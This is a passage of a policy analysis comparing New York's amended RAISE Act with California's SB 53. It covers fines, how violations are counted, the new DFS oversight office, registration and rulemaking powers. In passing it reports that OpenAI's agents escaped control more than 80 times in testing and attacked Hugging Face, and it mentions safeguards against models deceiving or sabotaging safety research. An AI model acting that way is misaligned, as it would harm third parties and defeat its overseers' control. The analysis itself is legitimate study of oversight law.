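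This route would reduce duplication, but the developer would still have to send the office a copy of each federally required incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates New York's law, so a federal guidance document that was voluntary everywhere else could become binding on a developer that chose this route. The route replaces only the incident-reporting rules, so the developer would still have to meet the act's other requirements, including those for its framework and transparency reports. If the federal standard later became weaker than New York's, the office would have to revoke the designation.

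One candidate is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that is not yet law. It has the same 24-hour period for imminent danger and requires other reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Its list of critical safety incidents follows the wording of SB 53 and New York's law, except that weight theft and loss of control are reportable even if nobody is killed or injured. That would bring back much of what New York dropped from the June bill, and it would probably have covered several of the 2026 incidents. But the *FRONTIER Act* sets no threshold for "loss of control," so the term could also cover trivial events. The June bill's requirement of increased risk would have limited this problem.

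The office could easily find this standard at least as strict as New York's. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that it would preempt state safeguards. If Congress passed the bill in that form, it might displace New York's reporting rules altogether, in which case developers would not need the state's option to comply through a federal standard.

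## Lower fines and who can be made to pay them

A large frontier developer that misses the 72-hour deadline risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, set those maximums ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million. The redline replaced both with the cap in California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, and DWT mentions reports that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million. The agreed version kept that cap for first violations but tripled it for later ones.

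All these figures are maximums. Both New York texts tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but neither explains how to measure severity.

The amendments also shortened the list of violations that carry a fine. The June bill allowed a fine for any breach of its section 1421, which contained all of a developer's duties, so the attorney general could have sued over missing test records as well as over a dangerous release. The final text, in the New York State Senate's print, allows a fine only when a large frontier developer does one of four things:

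1. It fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or the document does not comply with the law.
2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework.
3. It fails to report an incident as the law requires.
4. It fails to comply with its own framework.

The first item covers incomplete documents as well as missing ones, so a company could be fined for a framework that skips one of the ten required subjects. The list leaves out the duties to keep unredacted versions of documents for five years and to review the framework every year, so neither appears to carry a fine of its own. Omitting the yearly review probably matters little, because the framework must describe how the company updates it, and a company that ignores its own schedule violates the framework.

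### Smaller developers have duties but face no fines

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have duties, including incident reporting, but the violations section applies only to large frontier developers. If a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales lost control of a model that then injured two people, failing to report the incident would break the law, but the act provides no fine for that failure.

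New York's limit on who can be fined came from California. SB 53's fines also apply only to large frontier developers, according to the National Law Review. The limit is easy to miss in New York's version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the four kinds of failure but doesn't mention that only large developers can be fined for them.

The June bill's duties and fines applied to the same companies. The amendments gave smaller developers duties that many of them would not have had under the June bill, but no fine for ignoring those duties. The lack of a fine is defensible for the transparency report, which contains little about safety when the developer is small, but much harder to defend for incident reports. A $1 million fine would be 2.5% of revenue for a startup with $40 million in sales, which is heavy but survivable, and a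 court could set a lower figure.

### Court orders

The June bill also let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief". An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a declaration is a court ruling on what the law requires. The final text's violations section includes neither, so comparisons that list injunctions among the amended act's own remedies describe the June bill.

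The attorney general can probably still get an injunction in many cases under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets her ask a court to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in the conduct of a business and to order restitution and damages. Courts have read "illegal" to include breaches of other statutes. Section 1424 of the final text supports this use by preserving remedies under existing law. Section 63(12) applies to companies of any size, so she could also use it against a small developer that kept withholding incident reports, though it has no schedule of fines.

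A developer could respond that the legislature deliberately removed injunctions from the act and that a general statute should not restore them, though section 1424 makes that argument difficult. It could also argue that the violation was not repeated. The Executive Law counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a misleading public statement should qualify, but a single unreported incident might not. No court has ruled on either point.

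Section 63(12) also can't replace the deleted ban on unsafe releases. A judge could order a company to publish a missing report or keep a promise in its framework, but if a dangerous release broke no law, there would be no illegal act to stop.

### Counting violations

The total a company could owe depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which neither New York text defines. The final text's phrase "per subsequent violation" at least makes clear that fines can add up. The June bill's "any subsequent violation" probably meant the same.

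A dispute in California shows how much the count matters. In May 2026, OpenAI said in a published framework that it would rate each new model in four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, called this a breach of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

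If the Midas Project is right, a court could count one violation (a single failure to apply the framework), three (one for each release) or twelve (one for each missing rating). The table applies each law's maximum fines to those counts. The June bill did not require this kind of framework, so its column shows only what its fines would have totaled for the same number of violations.

| Number of violations | SB 53 | Final text | June bill |
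|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $70 million |
| 12 | $12 million | $34 million | $340 million |

The figures for New York depend on reading "subsequent" as later in time. A company could argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalized an earlier one. On that reading, all twelve violations in a first lawsuit would count as first violations, and the maximum under the final text would fall from $34 million to $12 million. The wording doesn't require an earlier judgment, but judges tend to read penalty clauses narrowly.

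Fines probably don't grow with each day that a violation continues. The final text sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register with the state, which suggests that the legislature specified daily penalties where it wanted them. A framework that is six months late is therefore more likely to count as one serious violation than as 180 separate ones.

### Can fines of this size deter?

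The table shows each maximum fine as a share of annual revenue, for a company at the revenue threshold and for one with a hundred times that revenue.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (final text, first violation) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million (final text, later violation) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| $10 million (June bill, first violation) | 2% | 0.02% |
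| $30 million (June bill, later violation) | 6% | 0.06% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million, the highest fine for a single repeat violation, in about half an hour. Suppose it could release a model a week early by skipping tests that its framework promises, and that this would raise its revenue for the week by 1%. It would gain about $9.6 million, more than three times the fine. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

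By the same calculation, the June bill's $10 million maximum for a first violation would barely have exceeded the gain, so a company that expected an even chance of escaping the fine would still have come out ahead. For the largest developers, the power to seek an injunction was the more serious threat, because a blocked release could cost them the whole gain. The cut in fines matters more for a company just above the revenue threshold. A $30 million fine would be 6% of its revenue, which could be most of a year's profit, while $3 million is closer to an ordinary legal expense.

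Deterrence also depends on consequences other than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a loss of goodwill among people who use AI as one risk of violating SB 53. A hospital or bank choosing between two suppliers might well avoid one that a state had sued for misleading the public about safety. An accusation without a lawsuit seems to deter less. The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, and the alleged failures over GPT-5.6 and Astra came later that year.

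An investigation can hurt a company more than a small fine, since it takes up executives' time and may expose internal documents. In California's inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company, in substance, of "stonewalling" by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so investigators may have to fight for more. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12), and she will need them more than she would have under the June bill, which entitled her to read safety protocols on request.

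The most substantial reply is that companies can also be liable under other laws, which can involve far larger sums and orders to change how a company works. California has relied on this liability so far.

### California's first year of enforcement

By early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53's penalty clause had become public. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

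The February accusation shows that such cases are hard partly because a company can dispute what its own framework requires. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating meant OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure that ability.

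A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from writing them unclearly, though a court wouldn't have to accept the company's reading, and in New York the words "in detail" would also count against a vague framework. The later accusation looks easier to prove because anyone can check whether a system card contains the four ratings. OpenAI could still argue that its evaluations under an older framework served the same purpose, but according to the Midas Project, that framework had no assessment for loss of control.

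In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, neither confirmed nor denied an investigation. He opened a formal one after the Hugging Face attack, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena around the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

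The older laws fit the case better. State officials had already said that SB 53 did not require a report of the attack, and that law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower maximum of $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's cap. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

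The suit supports the view that a developer faces legal risks beyond the fines in an AI safety law. But the case has only begun, and it is weak evidence about SB 53's own penalties, which nobody has yet had to pay. The suit also shows the value of injunctions, since an order to change the company's conduct is a large part of what California is asking for. New York's attorney general could bring a similar suit under section 63(12) or the state's ban on deceptive business practices. A claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards would fit those laws better than a claim that its testing was too dangerous.

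### Who can sue

Only the attorney general can sue for fines under the four headings. Both New York texts rule out a private right of action, so victims, customers and advocacy groups can't sue a developer for violating the act itself. Both also let a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

Private groups may still be able to sue under other laws. SB 53 gives them no right to sue either, but in November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in a California court, seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In New York, the final text preserves the right of anyone injured by a deceptive business practice to sue under the state's consumer law. A person who was only put at risk would have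 a much weaker case.

Enforcement therefore depends on how much effort the attorney general puts into it. On November 17, 2026, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead enforcement. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. It will also supply technical expertise to other investigations and draft policy proposals.

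A specialist team should be better than a general consumer lawyer at judging whether a company's tests match what it promised in its framework. But the team also covers privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and will help enforce state laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI. Those areas produce identifiable victims and frequent complaints, while a broken promise in a safety framework may harm nobody for years. ASSET also won't automatically receive incident reports or the summaries of internal-use risks, because developers send both to DFS. It can read the published frameworks and system cards, as the Midas Project did in California.

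## The new oversight office, registration and rulemaking

Under New York's final text, those reports will go to a DFS office set up specifically to run the act. The largest developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office can write rules. The June bill and SB 53 have no such office and rely on existing state agencies.

### DIGIT and its place in DFS

The act does not name the office, describing it only as an office within DFS that implements the act and reports to the superintendent, who heads the department. Hochul gave it a name in January 2026, when she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

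The governor also gave DIGIT a wider job than the act does. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes a plan for the office to oversee New York's AI and digital technology laws in general. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026), the acting head of DFS, presented it to legislators as part of the governor's work on online safety and called it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". The act still places it under the superintendent, however independent its daily work may be. Its staff may have to divide their time between frontier models and more ordinary online harms.

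Choosing DFS, which supervises banks and insurers, makes some sense because it has built a team for an unfamiliar technology before. Asrow told the legislators that under her leadership DFS had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. DFS licenses virtual currency companies and can examine them, but the RAISE Act does not provide for licenses or examinations, and it gives the office no express power to enter a laboratory, test a model or subpoena documents.

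Hochul did not announce DIGIT's first full-time employee until September 21, 2026. Marc Gilman, the Deputy Director for the RAISE Act, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school, Spangler reported. DFS employees with cybersecurity and AI experience were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to join in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). No figure for the office's budget or headcount has surfaced. A small team could handle filings from the few companies that train frontier models, but judging whether a company's tests for biological weapons are any good takes specialists, and the state has to compete with the laboratories to hire them.

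### What the largest developers must file

Registration opened on Tuesday, November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027. To register, a company files a disclosure statement. The final text, as the New York State Senate printed it, requires four kinds of information:

- The company's identity and every name under which it does business.
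- The address of its main place of business and of each office in New York State.
- Its major owners.
- A first, second and third contact person for questions from the office or other government bodies.

The rule on owners is much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years, including people who hold their shares through someone else. If the company's shares trade publicly, it has to list only owners of 50% or more, and most public companies have no such owner. A private laboratory would have to name a foreign investment fund with an 8% stake, but could leave it out after going public.

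The list of owners could help the office apply the act's $500 million revenue test, which counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The list would be most useful for companies that believe they are below the threshold, but those companies don't have to file one.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. A private company that frequently raises money could have to file several times a year, since each round may bring in a new 5% owner. The act sets no deadline for filing the new statement after a change. It also has no grace period for a company that grows into the upper tier. A developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 needs a current statement on January 1, 2028, probably before its accountants have closed the year's books.

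The four listed items are a minimum, because the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office could easily use that phrase to ask for facts that the act doesn't mention, such as the number of operations used to train each model. A company could object that the phrase covers only information of the same kind as the four items, but the wording has no such limit.

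The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. A reader can't tell whether a company missing from the list failed to register or isn't a large frontier developer. The act neither requires nor forbids publishing the owners' names. Its exemption from the public-records law doesn't mention disclosure statements, so if a journalist requested one, the state would need another ground to refuse.

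### Who pays for the office

DFS will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the office has to review their incident reports too. The charge covers only the cost of this act, so DFS can't use it to fund the rest of DIGIT's work.

The act doesn't say what each company's share of the office's cost should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three companies have registered, with revenues of $50 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each. If DFS set the shares in proportion to revenue, the companies would pay $5 million, $900,000 and $100,000. That would be fairer to the smallest company, but it could give a retailer with one frontier model a larger bill than a laboratory with ten. The office could choose the method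 by rule.

Charging the companies spares taxpayers the cost and lets the office's budget grow with its work, although DFS still needs the legislature's approval to spend the money. It also makes the office depend on a handful of payers, each with a reason to complain about the office's size. DFS is used to such complaints because it has long charged banks and insurers for supervision, but it can spread the cost of supervising them over far more companies.

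### A condition that has nothing to do with safety

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. This appears to be the strongest prohibition in the final text because it covers development as well as release, but a company can comply by filing a form and making a payment. The act gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete and accurate statement because the company's model is dangerous, so a developer could register and continue even if its model had failed every safety test. Filing late would break the law regardless of how safe the model was.

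If a company doesn't register, files false information or fails to pay on time, the office can hold a hearing and impose a penalty without going to court. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year would cost $365,000, which is less than four minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. For late payment, the office can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would double the bill, or just the debt.

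The penalty clause also contains a drafting slip. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act neither defines nor uses anywhere else. A court would probably read the term to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

The $1,000 daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty". The attorney general can also seek a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement seems to be one. She could also try to use the state's general law against repeated illegal business conduct to ask a court to stop an unregistered company from operating in New York. Such an order would hurt the company far more than the daily penalty, though the company could end the case by filing the form.

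### What the office can add by rule

Section 1429, the rulemaking clause, has two sentences. The first lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". For example, the office could explain how to count training operations, or how much a framework must contain to describe something "in detail". The second sentence lets the office "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency.

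One example is information after a critical safety incident, such as a follow-up report. Another is sending the office frontier AI frameworks, which companies currently only have to post on their websites. The remaining example, "sharing plans and protocols", could mean either that developers must share their plans and protocols with the office or that they must describe their plans for sharing information with others.

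The examples are not a complete list, because the clause says "including but not limited to". The office can probably impose such requirements, though a developer might argue that it may only "consider" them. The first sentence already lets the office adopt rules, and the second would be pointless if the office could not adopt the requirements it considered.

The clause could bring back some of what the amendments removed:

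| Removed from the June bill | Could the office restore it by rule? |
|---|---|
| The state's access to a nearly complete safety protocol | Probably, by requiring developers to send in unredacted frameworks |
| Test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Partly, by requiring developers to report their methods |
| Notice of stolen weights when nobody has been hurt | Arguably, as a separate reporting duty |
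| Automatic incident notices to the attorney general | Yes in practice, since the office can forward every report |
| Coverage of distilled models below 10^26 operations | No |
| The ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk | No |
| Fines of $10 million and $30 million | No |

The act lets developers redact documents they publish, but that permission doesn't mention documents sent privately to the state, so the office could ask for the full text of a framework. Keeping that text secret would be harder. The act's exemption from the public-records law does not mention frameworks, and it might not cover a report of a theft that fell short of a critical safety incident. A company could still rely on the general exemption for trade secrets, but it would have reason to resist a rule that offered no firmer protection.

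A developer could object to a rule on stolen weights for a different reason, arguing that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident. The office could reply that it was leaving the definition alone and asking for additional information about safety, as section 1429 allows, and either argument could succeed.

The last two rows are much clearer. Requiring a company to report its test results gives the state more information, but forbidding a release because the results are bad takes the decision away from the company, and no provision of the act gives the office that decision. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had settled a policy question that the legislature had debated for years without agreement. A rule against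 unsafe releases would be even easier to challenge, since the legislature passed such a ban and then repealed it.

The office can't raise the fines either, because the act sets the maximums, but it could create more grounds for fining large developers. The attorney general can penalize a large developer that fails to publish or transmit any document required "under this article", which probably includes documents required by the office's rules. Section 1429 isn't limited to large developers, so the office could also ask smaller developers for the safety information that their transparency reports leave out, but the act provides no fine for refusing.

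Neither WRFA-LP nor Spangler mentions a proposed rule among the steps announced in September. New York agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days before adopting it, so a rule first proposed in December could not take effect by January 1 unless the office used the emergency procedure.

### The kill switch and the proposed second act

Hochul raised the idea of an AI "kill switch" at the news conference introducing Gilman, but how far she meant to go is unclear. The summary attached to Spangler's article refers to the state possibly "requiring" such safeguards, while the article itself refers to the state investigating them. A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran is more specific about what a requirement might involve. It would make developers keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system.

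The office can investigate the idea of a kill switch under its existing powers, but it would almost certainly need new power to require one, for the same reason that it can't ban a release. It could require developers to report whether they can shut a model down, how long that would take and when they last tried. A company that can't shut its model down would have to disclose that, at least to the state.

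State Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October that would give DIGIT more power over developers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the office could limit the computing power companies use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York, and state-licensed examiners would assess companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years, so it would also cover well-funded laboratories with no sales.

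Ben Snyder, who directs state policy at Encode, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the bill's most important provisions, because the state and the public now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. He pointed to the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which outside researchers had limited access and only a few days. DIGIT would face a similar problem under the existing act, because it can require more documentation by rule but has no inspectors with a right to check its accuracy. The legislative session ends with 2026, so unless the bill passes in the next few weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

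### Annual reports and sharing with other governments

From January 1, 2028, the office must produce an annual report. The report must include the anonymized account of incidents, whatever the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, other relevant developments and any changes the office recommends to the act. SB 53 requires a similar report on incidents, starting a year earlier. The New York office has wide discretion over the rest of its report. It could compare companies' frameworks and point out which are vague, as long as it revealed no trade secrets or security details. Public criticism may be the office's most useful tool, because it can't reject a weak framework.

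The office must send this report to the governor and, in each house, to the leaders of both parties and the senior members of one technology committee. WRFA-LP calls it an annual public report, but the act doesn't expressly require the office to publish it. The report isn't exempt from the public-records law, so it would be hard to keep from the public for long.

The office may also share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks with "other governmental entities". In deciding whether to do so, it is to consider factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate. The act doesn't limit the recipients to New York agencies, so other states are eligible. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposed that states exchange these confidential reports over a secure platform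 that financial regulators already use. Narayan noted that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A state without a law like New York's may have no other way to learn about those models.

The wording of the act supports his claim that New York needs no new legislation to send the reports. Keeping them confidential is more difficult. New York's exemption for shared reports doesn't bind agencies in other states, where local law determines whether a newspaper or a competitor can get a copy. A secure platform protects a report from hackers but not from a records request, so New York would do well to share only with states whose laws protect such material. Otherwise, developers might include only as much detail in their summaries as the act requires.

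### The research center at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. The center will test frontier systems independently, do scientific research and train AI safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Spangler reports a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, and Chip Dispatch puts the center's total backing at $55 million. *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* (Telecompaper) reports that more than 80 researchers will use the Empire AI consortium's computers to evaluate advanced systems and "safety frameworks".

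That phrase could well include the frameworks that the RAISE Act requires, but the act gives the center no role in reviewing them. Its researchers can read what companies publish and test publicly available models. They would need the developer's consent to see an unreleased model or an unredacted framework. The office might be able to send them incident reports if a state university counts as a governmental entity.

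The center could still supply expertise that DIGIT lacks. If a company promised in its framework that its model would refuse to help with nerve agents, and the researchers found that the model readily helped, the attorney general would have independent evidence for a case that the company broke its promise or made a misleading statement. The researchers could also advise the office on which tests to ask about when it writes its rules. But a bad result from the Binghamton center would not require a company to change its framework or withdraw its model.

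## Claims that the law was gutted or strengthened

Supporters of the final text say New York now has a tougher law than California, and they cite DIGIT, an oversight office with no equivalent in SB 53 or the June bill. Critics say the governor gutted the June bill, and they cite the deleted ban on unsafe releases. Both claims can be right because each compares the final text with a different bill.

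### Three baselines

Some of the best-known criticism used another baseline, the governor's redline of December 2025. The redline closely mirrored California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), and the table assumes that the two matched wherever press reports mention no difference. Each cell compares the final text with the baseline at the top of the column.

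| Change | June bill | Redline | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have duties | Mixed | Same | Same |
| Coverage of distilled models | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Definition of a disaster | Mixed | Same | Same |
| Ban on unsafe releases | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Required content of the safety plan | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger |
| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Weaker | Same | Same |
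| State access to nearly unredacted plans | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Stronger | Same | Same |
| Reports to the state on internal use | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Rule on misleading statements | Mixed | Same | Same |
| 72-hour deadline and its triggers | Same | Stronger | Stronger |
| 24-hour notice when lives are in danger | Stronger | Same | Same |
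| Which incidents are reportable | Mixed | Same | Same |
| Public access to incident reports | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Maximum fines | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
| Court orders under the act itself | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Dedicated oversight office | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Registration and fees | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| General power to write rules | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
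| Whistleblower protection | Same | Unclear | Weaker |

One cell is marked "unclear" because press reports on the redline don't mention whistleblowers. The first row lists New York's coverage as the same as California's, but New York exempts its own universities. California has no such exemption, as Gluck notes.

The final text is weaker than the June bill in seven rows, stronger in six and mixed in five. It is stronger than the redline in seven rows and clearly weaker in none. It is stronger than SB 53 in seven rows and weaker only on whistleblowers. The rows are not equally important, however. The ban on unsafe releases could have kept a model off the market, while registration only requires a company to file a form and pay a share of the office's costs.

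### What each side said

The harshest claims date from the days after the redline went to the legislature on December 9, 2025. In The American Prospect, Dayen wrote of "Hochul's gutting of the RAISE Act". Lapowsky, in Transformer, quoted anonymous people who had reviewed the redline. One said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now "suddenly become the ceiling". Another saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". These remarks all predate the compromise between the governor and the sponsors, so none of them describes the law New York ended up with.

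City & State New York called the rules "watered down" in the headline of an article about the signing on December 19, but added that lawmakers "still got some wins". Four days after the signing, Berman and Oberfield wrote that the chapter amendments had considerably reduced the bill's reach, and that New York's law did not go substantively further than California's.

Gounardes, one of the law's sponsors, told City & State New York that they had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores, the other sponsor, said that they had gone further than California's SB 53 and shown that it was not the ceiling "as some in industry were trying to claim". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes Hochul's statement that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as well as Bores's claim to have "raised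 the floor". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, called the law a key victory and a rebuke to Big Tech's influence in the White House.

The companies welcomed it too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The New York Times that having laws in both New York and California was "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a single federal standard (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, also spoke favorably of the two states' laws, and that both companies called for federal legislation. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's tech industry lobbying group, said on the day of the signing that aligning the act with California's was "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

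The best-funded opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It had called the bill a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state laws, but Andrews points out that the group was attacking the June version. OpenAI's support for the final text therefore doesn't show that the company or Brockman had accepted the June bill.

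### Testing the claims

"Gutting" is a fair word for the redline if it is compared with the June bill. The redline replaced all of the June text and dropped the ban on unsafe releases. It kept a published safety plan, yearly reviews and fines, as Lapowsky acknowledged.

"Gutted" fits the final text less well than the earlier draft, though how much less depends on which critic's list is used. Dayen objected to five changes. The negotiators reversed one by restoring the 72-hour deadline, and softened two others by tripling the fine for repeat violations and requiring plans to describe safety measures in detail. They did not restore the ban on unsafe releases or most of the bill's specific safety requirements. Lapowsky's article also lists five differences, but the compromise changed only the fines, and only for repeat violations. It kept the revenue test, the focus on incidents that have already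 done harm and the gap for distilled models, and it left out the ban.

Dayen also said Big Tech favored the redline's language. Bloomberg Government likewise reported that the redline would remove key provisions the industry opposed. But Lapowsky's sources said it went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the June bill's wording to SB 53. Both sides had raised money for the governor. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held fundraisers for her, and one held by Bores brought in $250,000. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations have no impact on government decisions. The texts show that much of what the industry disliked was removed, but not why Hochul chose California's wording.

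When Gounardes claimed in December 2025 to have the strongest law in the country, only California had a comparable one. The claim was defensible as a comparison of the two texts, since New York's final version is stronger in most places where they differ. But California's SB 53 took effect less than two weeks after the RAISE Act was signed, and New York's final text won't take effect until a year after SB 53 did. Only California's law binds anyone in 2026, except during eight days in March when New York's June bill was apparently also in force.

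Bores said that the law went beyond SB 53, and Berman and Oberfield said that it did not do so in substance. Both are right, by different measures. New York added a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, registration and a new regulator, which improve the state's ability to learn of problems and act on them. None of these additions changes how safe a model has to be, which neither law specifies.

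The governor's "unified benchmark" is harder to reconcile with what Bores said, because every improvement on SB 53 is also a departure from it. The two laws share their definitions, their revenue threshold and the ten subjects of a framework. But a company has to meet different reporting deadlines, register in one state but not the other, and watch for rules that only New York's regulator can write. As more states passed their own laws, law firms described the result differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it an emerging patchwork.

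The sponsors' press release, which the New York State Senate published on the day of the signing, lists the protections that go beyond California's. Most of them match the final text. The claim that the law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" is misleading. The new office can share reports with a wider group of government bodies than California's law names, but the public gets no more access than in California, and less than it might have had under the June bill.

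Some of the praise is based on a fourth baseline, no New York law at all. Bores said that he and his allies had defeated attempts to "wipe out this bill", and a veto was a real possibility. Compared with having no law, any signed version was a gain, so the Tech Oversight Project could reasonably call it a victory even though OpenAI and Tech:NYC were also pleased. The size of the gain depends on what New York's law adds for companies that California already regulates.

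### Was a copy of SB 53 redundant?

Lapowsky compares the redline with the privacy laws that technology companies have promoted in one state after another. Residents of a state without a privacy law have no rights under another state's law, so even a weak copy gives them some rights. SB 53 works differently because its duties fall on the companies. Once a developer has published its framework for California, New Yorkers can read it too. A New York law requiring the same document would not produce a second framework or, on its own, more safety testing. Lapowsky concludes that the main difference would be that New York's attorney general could also punish violators.

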